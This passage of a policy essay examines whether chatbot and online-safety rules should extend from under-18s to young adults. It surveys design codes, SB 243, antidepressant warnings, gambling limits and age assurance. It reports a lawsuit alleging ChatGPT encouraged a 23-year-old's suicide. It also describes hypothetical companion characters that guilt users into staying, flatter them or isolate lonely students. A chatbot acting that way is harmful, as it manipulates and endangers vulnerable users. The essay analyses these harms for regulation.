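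The finding is a reason to doubt that risks end at 18, but it does not support a limit of 25. The yearly data stopped at age 21, so they could not reveal a sensitive period at 23. In a separate comparison across ages, the link between social media use and satisfaction was more negative among men aged 26 to 29 than among those aged 22 to 25. Participants also estimated their own use, and another change in their lives could have affected both use and satisfaction.

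*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) studied 373 Americans aged 18 to 24, of whom 295 chose to take a week's break from social media. Few stopped completely, but average use fell from 1.9 hours a day to half an hour. Depression scores fell from 6.0 to 3.9 on a 27-point scale. Anxiety and insomnia also improved, but loneliness did not.

People who volunteer for a break and are paid to take part may report feeling better because they expect to. Participants with the worst symptoms improved most, but their scores would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Participants' daily ratings of mood and anxiety did not change significantly. Calvert and colleagues had no randomised control group and did not follow anyone after the week ended. Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Am I Happier Without You?* that earlier research on such breaks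 had also produced mixed results.

Even a firm result about social media might not apply to chatbots. In Calvert's study, symptoms were more closely linked to comparing oneself unfavourably with others than to hours of use, and a private chatbot doesn't show users other people's holidays and parties. The possible explanation for the result at 19 applies better to chatbots, since a student who has lost touch with her friends may miss them whichever app she uses.

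### A lawsuit over a 23-year-old

Trials of a few weeks with paid volunteers are unlikely to capture the rarest and worst outcomes, some of which have led to lawsuits. Zane Shamblin died by suicide in July 2025, at 23. His parents sued OpenAI that November, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his isolation from his family and encouraged him to end his life. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

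Shamblin was too old for any protection reserved for teenagers. But OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025, so the parents of a 17-year-old would not have received an alert that July either. Other people filed similar suits against the company on the same day as the Shamblin suit, including one about a 17-year-old boy and others about men in their forties.

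## How age-appropriate design codes work and why they stop at 18

At 23, Zane Shamblin was also too old for most of the laws that make online services adapt to young users. Many of these laws are age-appropriate design codes, which require services to fit their design and use of data to the ages of the children likely to use them. The UK's Children's Code, the first of its kind, came into force in 2020. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, sets out the code's 15 standards in *Age appropriate design* (2022).

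### Which chatbots the Children's Code covers

The code covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the company made them for adults. The ICO takes "likely" to mean more probable than not, and considers how much a service appeals to children and what the company does to keep them out. Eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults (Ofcom, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026), so general assistants almost certainly qualify.

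The code does not cover a companion app for adults if its owner keeps children out. It also excludes services that specifically offer counselling to children, but it covers general wellbeing apps.

Whether young adults benefit from these rules depends partly on whether children use the same service. A study aid built for university students may have so few users under 18 that the code doesn't apply to it. The general assistant that the same students use is covered because schoolchildren use it too. Its provider must either establish users' ages with a level of certainty appropriate to the risks or apply the standards to all users, including 20-year-olds.

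### Best interests and age bands

The first standard makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in design. Companies may still pursue profit, but the ICO thinks it unlikely that commercial interests will outweigh a child's right to privacy.

Suppose a 17-year-old tells a chatbot about her parents' divorce. Before launching the service, the company should have worked out what harm its use of such messages could do. The ICO's list of possible harms includes compulsive use, poor sleep and encouragement of unhealthy behaviour. If the company finds a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the ICO before going ahead.

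The ICO also divides childhood into five bands: 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17, which it calls "approaching adulthood". For the youngest children, it recommends simple rules and prompts to fetch a parent. For 16- and 17-year-olds, it recommends explaining the risks, letting them decide, and pointing them to sources of help, including their parents. It says this group has fairly good online skills but still tends to behave impulsively.

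A sixth band for people aged 18 to 25 would continue this pattern if it relied on clear explanations and easy access to help. Blocking information or alerting parents would reverse the pattern, because a 19-year-old would then have less freedom than the ICO recommends for a 17-year-old.

### Defaults, profiling and nudges

Many children never change a setting, so the code requires high-privacy settings by default unless the company has a compelling reason not to use them. The chatbot could use the 17-year-old's message to write its reply, because it can't answer her without it. But it shouldn't bring up the divorce a week later unless she has turned on its memory, or the company can show that the basic service doesn't work without memory. The ICO also treats marketing and service improvement as separate from the basic service, so the company should give her as much choice as it can about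 whether it trains later models on her conversations.

These settings would protect her privacy but might not make her less attached to the chatbot, since memory had little effect on users' feelings in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Profiling means using a person's data to predict things such as their health, interests or behaviour. Companies must turn it off by default, and if a child turns it on, they must protect the child from harmful results. For example, a chatbot might infer from months of messages that a girl worries about her weight and start suggesting diets. The ICO would hold the company responsible for those suggestions because they were based on her data.

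A nudge is a design feature that steers people towards the choice the designer prefers, such as a large green "yes" button beside a tiny "no". The code bans nudges that lead children to share unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings. A chatbot therefore couldn't tell the girl that it would understand her much better if she turned on its memory.

The ban doesn't cover nudges that keep her talking. A separate standard on harmful uses of data covers some of them, because the ICO thinks features that use children's data to make it hard for them to leave probably break the law. A companion character that replies to her goodbye with "But you said you had nobody else tonight" is using what she told it, but one that gives every user the same plea to stay may be using no personal data, in which case the standard would not apply.

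### What the code leaves out

Suppose the girl opens a new account, with memory and profiling off, and asks how to live on 600 calories a day. The chatbot could give her a meal plan, refuse, or explain the danger and suggest that she see a doctor. Her privacy settings would be the same in each case, and the code has no standard for choosing between the replies. The ICO states that it does not regulate content.

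A lawyer could argue for a broader reading. The user's question is personal data, and the code forbids using children's data in ways shown to damage their wellbeing, so a harmful reply might count as a harmful use of that data. The 5Rights Foundation, a British children's charity, takes a broad view in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, arguing that the code can stop AI companies from manipulating children if the companies apply all 15 standards. But the broader reading would require the ICO to judge individual replies, which is very close to regulating content.

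A version of the code for young adults would have the same gap. It could restrict what a company does with the things a 20-year-old confides to a chatbot, but it would do little to stop the chatbot from flattering her, giving her bad advice or claiming to love her.

### Slow enforcement

A company that ignores the code doesn't automatically break the law, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether the company has complied with data protection law. The ICO can fine a company that hasn't complied up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

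In practice, enforcement takes years. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 over its use of children's data, and the case was still in the courts when the regulator responded to a government consultation in 2026. *Information Commissioner’s response to ‘Growing up in the online world’* also describes a second dispute with TikTok. In March 2025 the ICO began investigating how TikTok uses children's data to recommend videos and demanded information from the company. TikTok appealed against the demand and does not have to hand anything over until the appeal ends. Reddit has also appealed against a fine for failing to keep out children under 13.

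The ICO reports clear improvements in how platforms treat children's data, so the code has had some effect without court rulings. But no service fully complies with it, according to the 5Rights Foundation. The regulator has to choose its cases by the harm at stake, and complaints about the treatment of 22-year-olds would compete with complaints about ten-year-olds.

### Why the limit is 18

The ICO's code stops at 18 because Parliament told the ICO to write a code for children and to take account of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. That 1989 treaty protects people until they turn 18, unless they legally become adults earlier. The ICO did not choose the age by studying how people use the internet, and Parliament would have to change the law to cover 19-year-olds.

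The treaty's limit reflects the age at which most countries consider people able to manage their own affairs. A company often relies on its contract with a user as the legal basis for using her data. If she is too young to make a binding contract, she can cancel it and the company loses that basis. In England, this problem largely ends when she turns 18.

But legal capacity doesn't fully explain the limit. People in Scotland can generally make binding contracts at 16, and children across the UK can consent to an online service's use of their data at 13, yet the code protects all of them until they turn 18. The age of adulthood in English law has also changed; it was 21 until 1970.

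Parents' legal responsibility for a child also ends at 18, so tools that depend on it have no obvious equivalent for young adults. A mother who could read her 20-year-old's conversations would be intruding on another adult. These tools are controversial even for children. One American bill, the CHATBOT Act, would set up family accounts through which parents supervise young children's use of chatbots. Mullin (2026) argues against it on civil-liberties grounds in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

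Other reasons for the code still apply after 18. A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* lists what British law has, since 2025, required services that children are likely to use to consider: how best to protect and support children, that children may be less aware of the risks of sharing data, and that their needs differ by age. Turning 18 doesn't make a user aware of the risks of sharing data. But some 60-year-olds know less about them than an 18-year-old does, and adults of all ages leave default settings alone and fall for misleading buttons. These are reasons to protect all adults, without a special rule for young ones.

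Only the argument from development applies to young adults in particular. The ICO's remarks about impulsive 17-year-olds would apply to many 19-year-olds, and Cohen and colleagues found weaker self-control under negative emotion up to age 21. But that was one small experiment, and it doesn't support a limit of 25.

The type of rule also affects how much the age limit matters. A private default barely restricts a young adult, since she can change it in a few seconds, but a ban on certain topics takes away a choice that the law otherwise leaves to her. The British government plans to use defaults as a middle step for older teenagers. According to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), children under 16 will lose access to major social media platforms from spring 2027. People aged 16 and 17 will keep access, but livestreaming and contact from strangers will be turned off by default.

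### Design codes in America and Europe

California passed a design code in 2022 that was modelled on the British one and also covered people under 18. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued before the code took effect, arguing that it violated the constitutional right to free speech.

California's law required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies judge on the state's behalf what was harmful for children to see. In March 2025, a lower court blocked the whole law, partly on the grounds that it depends on content, since officials have to look at a service's content to decide whether children are likely to use it. California appealed the ruling.

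Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont have since passed codes for under-18s. Vermont's, which takes effect in January 2027, is meant to avoid California's problem by focusing on design. It bars companies from using minors' data or designing their services in ways that foreseeably cause emotional distress or compulsive use, but what a minor reads or watches on a service doesn't by itself prove a violation. This distinction between design and content is easier to apply to a video app, where the company can turn off autoplay without changing the videos, than to a companion character that begs a teenager not to log off, because the character's words are both the content and the design feature that keeps her there.

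A code for young adults would also face a legal obstacle in the United States. American courts let states keep some sexual material from minors that adults have a right to see. In June 2025, the Supreme Court relied on this difference when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages. A state that limited what a chatbot may tell a 19-year-old would restrict what an adult may read, which is much harder to justify.

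In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend making minors' accounts private by default and turning off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay. They also recommend that platforms not push their built-in chatbots on minors. But the act defines a platform as a service that stores users' material and spreads it to the public, so a chatbot that only answers one person in private may not qualify. Some other EU rules have no cut-off at 18, including the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age.

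### Laws about the conversation itself

Some newer laws concern what a chatbot says. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A general assistant might fit this definition if people use it for company, but the law exempts ordinary customer-service bots. Some of the law's duties protect all users, while others apply only when the company knows a user is a minor.

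| Duty under SB 243 | For adults | For known minors |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | If a reasonable person could be misled | Always |
| Follow a procedure for suicidal messages, including referral to a crisis service | Yes | Yes |
| Remind users at least every three hours to take a break | No | Yes |
| Take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and encouragement of sexual acts | No | Yes |

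A 20-year-old therefore gets the suicide protections but not the reminders. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue the company, whatever their age. Companies must also publish their suicide procedures and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

The line between the two columns is a political choice. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human. It applies to users of all ages, so the company doesn't have to know who is 17 and who is 20. The reminder is also only a small burden on adults who don't need it.

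Congress has concentrated on minors. The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18 and require companies to verify users' ages. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but it was still a bill in August, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reviewed it in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026).

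The House of Representatives passed a different child-safety package by 267 votes to 117 in June. It left out a general duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). A Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals, some of which cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Even if the two chambers agree, a 19-year-old will probably gain little, because the bills mostly protect children.

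Britain is filling a gap in its Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers chatbots that search the web or let users share material with one another, but not necessarily those that only talk to a single person. In February 2026 the government said it would make all chatbot providers comply with the act's duties on illegal content, which would protect adults as well. The plan in the DCMS fact sheet adds chatbot measures for children. Ministers intended to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026.

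In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes that took effect for companion chatbots in March 2026. Companies must prevent these chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors or giving them material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The codes give 18-year-olds none of these protections, although encouragement of suicide is no less dangerous to them.

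China's approach is broader and includes adults. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would have required a reminder to all users after two hours of continuous use. They would also have required a person to take over the conversation if any user announced a plan to commit suicide. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

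The Chinese draft also singled out one group of adults, the elderly. Companies would have had to help older users name an emergency contact, and could not have offered them a chatbot that imitated a relative. This shows that lawmakers can write age-specific chatbot rules for adults, though they may not think of young adults first.

### The case against copying social media rules

ITIF argues that American lawmakers are reusing policies that already failed on social media. It objects to compulsory age checks because all adults would have to go through them to protect a minority of users. It also considers "harm" too vague a basis for a legal duty, since companies that fear lawsuits may refuse to discuss suicide, eating disorders or sexuality with anyone. Such refusals would also affect a 20-year-old who wants to understand her own eating disorder.

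The think tank also rejects comparisons with tobacco, pointing out that every cigarette is harmful, while chatbots differ and many are useful. It finds no good evidence that people become addicted to chatbots. The low dependence in the four-week ChatGPT trial is consistent with this for the average user, but it doesn't help much in judging the rare, severe cases that have prompted new laws.

ITIF is less convincing on flattery. It opposes bans on sycophantic replies partly because users prefer them, and cites a study in which people preferred such replies even when the advice was bad. But a reply that people like can still harm them, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels suggest. ITIF argues more convincingly that "sycophancy" is hard to define in law, because a polite answer and a flattering one can look alike.

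It also calls for laws to separate companion apps from general assistants, which it says are not designed to simulate relationships. The Virginia commission JCOTS rejects that distinction, and the evidence on use supports JCOTS. Most British adults who seek company or comfort from AI use general assistants, so a law confined to companion apps would not cover that use.

The 5Rights Foundation has a different answer to the claim that older rules don't suit the new technology. It argues that existing law already protects children's privacy and safety when companies follow it, but that they don't. This is a fair reply about data and default settings, but it doesn't answer the whole objection because the Children's Code covers too little of what chatbots say.

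Both sides accept some specific duties. ITIF supports procedures like those in SB 243 for conversations about suicide, along with labels on paid content and professional standards for chatbots that offer therapy. All of these could apply to adults without age checks. ITIF's main alternatives to age checks are parental controls and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's. Neither would help a student who has left home and bought her own phone.

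## Laws and industry rules that already protect young adults

Some laws treat young adults differently from older adults. American shops can't sell alcohol or tobacco to anyone under 21, and regulators of medicines, gambling, advertising and credit have also written rules for people in their late teens and early twenties. The evidence for some of these rules is much stronger than for others.

### How antidepressants got a warning for ages 18 to 24

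The age limit with the best evidence concerns antidepressants. According to Psychiatric Times' *Relationship between antidepressant initiation and suicide risk*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, in October 2004 about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients under 18. In pooled trials, children and adolescents on antidepressants had shown such thoughts or behaviour nearly twice as often as those on a placebo. The FDA's advisers recommended checking adults for the same effect.

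*Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) reported on 372 randomised trials with 99,231 participants. FDA staff had asked eight drug companies for data from their trials, most of them unpublished. The main results are based on the 77,207 people treated for psychiatric illness, because suicidal thoughts and behaviour were very rare among the others.

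They tested age groups in a set order, starting with whether the drugs raised the risk for adults as a whole. If not, they would test people under 25, the adults most like children, and would test those aged 25 to 34 only if they found an increase in the under-25s. The set order guards against dividing the data by age in many ways until one happens to show a difference.

| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 on antidepressants | Per 1,000 on placebo | Estimated change per 1,000 | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
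|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 13.4 | 8.0 | +5.3 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) |
| 25–64 | 5.8 | 6.9 | −1.5 | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) |
| 65 and over | 3.1 | 10.0 | −6.3 | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) |

Among people under 25, 64 of the 4,780 on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, as did 21 of the 2,621 on placebo. The odds were therefore 64 to 4,716 and 21 to 2,600, which gives an odds ratio of 1.68. Stone and colleagues compared patients only with others in the same trial, which lowered the ratio to 1.62. This method also explains why the estimated changes in the table differ slightly from the results of simple subtraction.

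The result for under-25s is uncertain on its own, since the interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The result for suicidal behaviour alone was clearer (odds ratio 2.30, interval 1.04 to 5.09). The best evidence for an age-specific warning is the direct comparison between age groups, in which the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was about twice as high in people under 25 as in everyone older (2.05, interval 1.26 to 3.34). The drugs' effect therefore varied with age, and few chatbot trials have been able to test for a similar difference.

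The extra risk was small for any one patient. An increase of 5.3 per 1,000 means one more person with suicidal thoughts or behaviour for about every 190 young adults treated. Eight people in all the trials died by suicide, too few to tell whether the drugs affected the suicide rate. Most trials lasted eight to ten weeks, and trials like these rarely admit the patients at highest risk.

### Whether the risk really changes at 25

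The odds ratio was 0.76 for people aged 25 to 34 and 0.78 for those aged 35 to 44, so the increase seems to disappear soon after 25. When Stone and colleagues treated age as a continuous variable, the odds ratio fell by 2.6 per cent per year of age. At that rate, a ratio of 1.62 would fall to about 1.24 after ten years (1.62 × 0.974¹⁰), well above the 0.76 they found. This suggests a sudden drop in the mid-twenties, but the margins of error are wide enough that a steady decline could have produced the same figures.

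People aged 45 to 54 had an odds ratio for suicidal behaviour of 2.29, almost the same as for under-25s, but this was based on only 20 cases and could easily be chance. Stone and colleagues also put everyone under 25 in one group, so their results don't show whether an 18-year-old is at more risk than a 24-year-old.

Stone and colleagues suggest that antidepressants have two separate effects, relieving depression in many patients and provoking suicidal thoughts or behaviour in a few. Consistent with this, the largest increase in suicidal behaviour was among under-25s with psychiatric conditions other than depression, who had less depression for the drugs to relieve. They doubt that patients on the drugs only became more willing to report suicidal thoughts, because that would not easily explain why the effect varied with age. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* also describes an observational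 study with a similar age pattern, in which a common type of antidepressant was associated with more suicidal acts among adolescents and fewer among adults.

In May 2007 the FDA asked antidepressant manufacturers to extend the warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior to patients aged 18 to 24. Doctors can still prescribe the drugs to patients this age, but the label includes an instruction to monitor them closely, especially in the first weeks. According to *Safe use of SSRIs in young adults*, the new warning also mentions the benefits of treating depression because prescriptions were falling.

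Evidence of this quality would be hard to produce for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot raised the rate of suicidal thoughts or behaviour among young adults as much as antidepressants did, from 8.0 to 13.4 per 1,000. A trial would need about 11,400 young adults, split evenly between the chatbot and a control group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The four-week ChatGPT trial had 981 participants of all ages.

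### The dispute over whether the warnings reduced treatment

A warning can also do harm if it discourages people from getting treatment they need. Robert Valuck, Anne Libby and colleagues found that after the FDA's first warnings about children, doctors also diagnosed and treated depression in adults less than expected from earlier trends.

In 2014 Christine Lu and colleagues published a larger study of American health-plan records. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31 per cent below its earlier trend among adolescents, 24 per cent below among people aged 18 to 29, and 15 per cent below among older adults. The FDA had not yet extended the warning to young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 34 per cent above trend among young adults. Suicides did not change significantly in any age group.

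Critics replied that poisonings of this kind are a poor measure of suicide attempts, since they miss most attempts and include some accidents. News coverage or other changes in medicine could also have affected prescribing. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the studies that tracked trends before and after the warnings. They concluded that the warnings had reduced young people's treatment and that more poisonings and suicides had followed. The fall in treatment is now fairly well established, but its effect on suicide is still disputed.

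The harm from a fall in treatment depends on how many people the drugs help. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* cites an analysis of trials in children and adolescents in which one extra patient became suicidal for every 143 treated, while one benefited for every eight. If 1,000 such patients went untreated, about seven fewer would become suicidal, but about 125 would miss the benefit. These figures are not for young adults, but they show how a warning about a real risk can do more harm than good.

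A chatbot rule could have a similar side effect if it made companies afraid to let their chatbots discuss depression.

### Lower stakes for young gamblers

In a more recent example, Britain limited stakes on online slot machines to £5 a spin for all adults in April 2025, and to £2 for people aged 18 to 24 in May 2025. DCMS's *Government response to consultation* (2024) cites a survey in which 1 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 had a gambling problem, compared with 0.3 per cent of all adults. The government added that young adults tend to have less money, may be managing it for the first time and may have moved away from people who could help them. It also cited continuing brain development, which is a weaker reason because brain scans do not measure how well people judge a bet.

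Slot players aged 18 to 24 were less likely than older players to stake more than £2 on most of their spins (2.1 per cent compared with 3.9 per cent). The government argued both that young adults are more prone to gambling problems and that the same loss hurts them more.

The £2 limit slows losses. A spin must last at least 2.5 seconds, so a player can make at most 1,440 an hour. At £5 a spin they could stake £7,200 in that time, compared with £2,880 at £2. If the game pays back 95 per cent of stakes on average, the player's expected loss at that pace falls from £360 an hour to £144.

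Sixty per cent of respondents to the consultation's question about young adults favoured a limit of £2 or less for that age group. Many of them wanted the same low limit for everyone. Gambling companies warned that separate limits would be costly to introduce, and DCMS gave them an extra six weeks. DCMS expected any company that still could not tell the two age groups apart to limit all its customers to £2.

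Nobody yet knows how well the lower limit works. The government had expected the two limits together to reduce companies' revenue from online slots by about 5 per cent. Instead, revenue in January to March 2026 was 12 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025, when neither limit applied, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). The share of sessions lasting more than an hour fell from 5.9 to 4.4 per cent, but some companies had changed how they measured sessions. These figures don't separate players by age, and revenue might have grown even more without the limits. The Gambling Commission expected the first findings from its evaluation by the end of 2026.

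Britain is also introducing automatic checks on gamblers who may be in financial difficulty. Once the system is complete, customers aged 25 or over will be checked if they deposit more than £1,000 in a day or £3,000 in 90 days, after subtracting withdrawals. For younger customers, the limits will be £750 and £2,000 (Gambling Commission, *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*, 2026). The checks look for signs of debt, so a student who can afford her losses may be able to keep gambling.

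### Credit cards before 21

Before 2010, American banks often handed out T-shirts or pizza on university campuses to students who applied for credit cards. Politicians worried that students were starting adult life in debt. In a 2009 survey by the student lender Sallie Mae, undergraduates' average card balance was about $3,200.

Congress passed the CARD Act in 2009, and its rules for young borrowers took effect in February 2010. Credit card applicants under 21 must show that they can make the payments independently or find someone 21 or older who can pay and will share responsibility for the debt. The act also bans gifts for students who apply on or near a campus and requires card companies to disclose their marketing agreements with universities.

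The economists Peter Debbaut, Andra Ghent and Marianna Kudlyak found that the act made people under 21 less likely to have a card. They also found that young borrowers were among the least likely to default seriously on their cards, and that people who got a card early went on to default less and were more likely to get a mortgage while young. Careful people may apply earlier, so this doesn't prove that having a card helped them. The findings still cast doubt on the idea that young adults are unusually bad borrowers.

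Campus marketing is restricted for a different reason, which is that some sellers seek out inexperienced customers. A company that offers a chatbot through a university could likewise disclose its agreement with the university without checking anyone's age.

### Advertisements with nobody under 25

Under British advertising rules, nobody who is, or seems to be, under 25 may drink, gamble or play a significant role in most advertisements for alcohol or gambling. The rules are meant to protect children and young people, who may copy those they see as peers. Setting the limit at 25 also leaves a margin for error, since an actor of that age is unlikely to pass for 17. Research on alcohol advertising gives this reasoning some support, but it does not show that a 24-year-old actor influences viewers more than a 26-year-old one.

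The age limit of 25 is strict. CAP's *Betting and gaming featuring under 25s*, guidance from the body that writes the code, describes a 2012 ruling against an advertisement featuring the footballer Luis Suárez, who was 24. Since 2013, gambling companies have been allowed to show an athlete under 25 where customers can place a bet directly, such as on the company's own website, but only to illustrate a bet on that athlete. Three companies broke the rule in 2015 by tweeting pictures of the golfer Jordan Spieth. CAP's *Alcohol featuring under 25s* describes a cider advertisement that broke the equivalent alcohol rule because viewers would infer that its characters were university students.

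Most advertisers seem to comply. The ASA, which enforces the code, used software to find faces in about 13,000 online advertisements from July to November 2025, and staff reviewed those with people who might be under 30. Of the 4,841 advertisements with faces, 1.7 per cent clearly broke the rules and another 7.8 per cent may have. Clear breaches were more common for alcohol (2.5 per cent) than for gambling (0.4 per cent). The ASA focused on brands with links to youth culture or a record of breaking rules, so other brands may comply more often. The figures don't measure whether the rules reduce drinking or gambling.

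The ASA has already applied the rule to an AI-generated character. In September 2026 it banned a TikTok advertisement for the betting company Midnite, according to Tupikova's *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character* (2026). The marketing firm that made the advertisement argued that the man in it was not real and so had no age, but the ASA based its decision on how young he appeared. Browne Jacobson's *Star players, big stakes* reports that the ASA had also found that an AI-generated picture of the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold broke a separate rule against gambling advertisements that appeal strongly to children.

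The same approach could work for companion characters. A regulator could forbid a character that looks or talks like a 20-year-old student from promoting drinking or betting, whoever is using it. The company would not need to know the user's age, but it would have to control what the character says in millions of private conversations. Those would be harder for a regulator to check than an advertisement, which doesn't change from one viewer to the next.

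### How EU law judges a practice aimed at students

Consumer law in the European Union can protect young adults without setting an age limit. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts usually judge a sales practice by how it would affect the average consumer, whom they presume to be reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If a company directs the practice at a particular group, courts judge it by how it would affect the average member of that group.

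Suppose a company advertises a study assistant to first-year students, and the assistant recommends a credit card during a conversation about rent. A court would consider how an average first-year student would react. Under the directive's general test, it would ask whether the company had fallen short of the care and honesty expected in its trade, and whether the practice was likely to lead that average student to a decision she would not otherwise have made. If the assistant hid that the bank was paying for the recommendation, a student would have a good case, and she would not have to prove that students are easier to persuade than other people.

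The directive also covers people who are especially vulnerable because of their "age or credulity", even if the company aimed the practice at everyone. The company must have been able to reasonably foresee that the practice would distort the decisions of that clearly identifiable group. A 22-year-old would find this provision harder to use, because the trials of chatbot persuasion do not clearly show that her age makes her vulnerable.

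Both tests apply only to commercial practices. The European Commission interprets the tests broadly enough to include a user's decision to keep using a service, so they might cover a companion character that makes a student feel guilty for logging off. They would not normally cover a chatbot that gives her a false idea of how much other students drink, unless it was trying to sell her something. The average student also isn't necessarily easier to mislead, since a court might decide that she knows more about chatbots than older people do.

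### Exploiting age under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whether or not anything is being sold. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

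The act gives no ages, so in principle it could protect a 19-year-old. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines focus on children and older people, and a regulator would still have to show that her vulnerability came from her age. Loneliness after leaving home is common at 19, but it comes from the move rather than from age. The small experiment that found weaker emotional self-control up to age 21 might help the regulator show that age was the cause.

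Marketing a chatbot to students does not break this rule by itself. A regulator would have a plausible case against a company if its companion character picked out new students who had made no friends, urged them to stop trying to make any, and kept them talking through the night until they failed their exams. The regulator would have to show that the character exploited something about the students' age and caused serious harm. An assistant that only flatters such students would probably not break the rule.

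The act separately bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, whatever the victim's age. This ban may be easier to apply to a chatbot that secretly manipulates students, because it doesn't require showing that 19-year-olds are vulnerable.

### Inexperience and romantic feelings in Japanese law

Until April 2022, people aged 18 and 19 in Japan could usually cancel a contract they had made without a parent's consent. They lost that right because parliament voted in June 2018 to lower the age of majority from 20 to 18. In the same month, parliament amended the Consumer Contract Act to let people cancel contracts that sellers had obtained in certain unfair ways, starting in June 2019.

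One amendment lets a customer cancel a purchase if the seller exploited her anxiety. She must have been excessively worried about something important, such as finding a job or her appearance, because she lacked experience of life. The seller must have known this, exploited it, and told her without good reason that she needed the product. This rule might cover a company that persuades a student he'll never find work without its expensive course.

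Another covers what the Japanese call "date sales". It applies when an inexperienced customer has romantic or similar feelings for the seller and wrongly believes that they are mutual. If the seller knows this and says that the relationship will end unless the customer signs, she can cancel the contract.

Neither rule has an age limit. A 40-year-old with little relevant experience can use them, while an experienced 19-year-old may not be able to. This fits the evidence that uncertainty and lack of knowledge may matter more than age, but it makes cases harder to decide because a court has to examine each customer's circumstances.

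A companion character that threatens to leave unless a lonely user buys a subscription acts much like a date seller. But lawmakers wrote the rule for human sellers, and a court would have to decide whether a chatbot can count as one and whether its company knew about the user's feelings. A user who understands that the character is software may not believe that it loves her back, even if she would be heartbroken to lose it. If the character is free, she also has no contract to cancel, even if she spends her evenings with it.

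## How a service learns a user's age, and what mistakes cost

British gambling companies can set a lower stake limit for a 22-year-old because they must verify every customer's age before taking a bet. A chatbot company often knows only the date of birth a user typed in. To treat young adults differently, it would need a better way of establishing users' ages, which is called age assurance.

### Typed birthdays, documents and faces

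The cheapest way for a service to learn a user's age is to ask. Nobody checks the answer, so a 15-year-old can claim to be 30. Some services don't ask at all. Koh (2026) points out in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that people can talk to Google's Gemini without an account.

A government document gives an exact date of birth. In *Age Assurance Online*, a technical review for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) rate documents as highly accurate, although some people use fake or borrowed ones and many have none. They consider age limits above 18 easier to enforce than lower ones because many minors have no document to show. A company could tell a 25-year-old from a 26-year-old by checking IDs, but it would have to persuade every user to show one.

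Software can also estimate age from a selfie. The US standards institute, NIST, tested 33 such systems on photographs of visa applicants, and the best was wrong by 2.7 years on average. Yoti, a British company, reports an average error of 1.1 years for 18-year-olds with better pictures. Even errors that small can put people on the wrong side of a cut-off. Rescorla and colleagues cite an Australian trial of Yoti's system in which 25 per cent of 17-year-olds would have passed as 18 or older, while more than half of 18-year-olds would have failed.

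Companies therefore usually add a buffer, for example by requiring people to look at least 20 or 21 and asking anyone who looks younger for a document. A teenager who fails can still change her glasses and try again. To stop her, the company would have to keep records of people who failed, many of whom are children.

### What a conversation gives away

Details that users mention can suggest their age, such as a complaint about a landlord or a phone confiscated by their mother. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could use such clues in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*. They generated 8,328 conversations in Chinese, including deliberately confusing ones in which young adults had problems typical of teenagers. No speaker in the 1,665 test conversations gave an age or school year. The system found 90 per cent of the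 minors, and 94 per cent of the speakers it flagged were minors.

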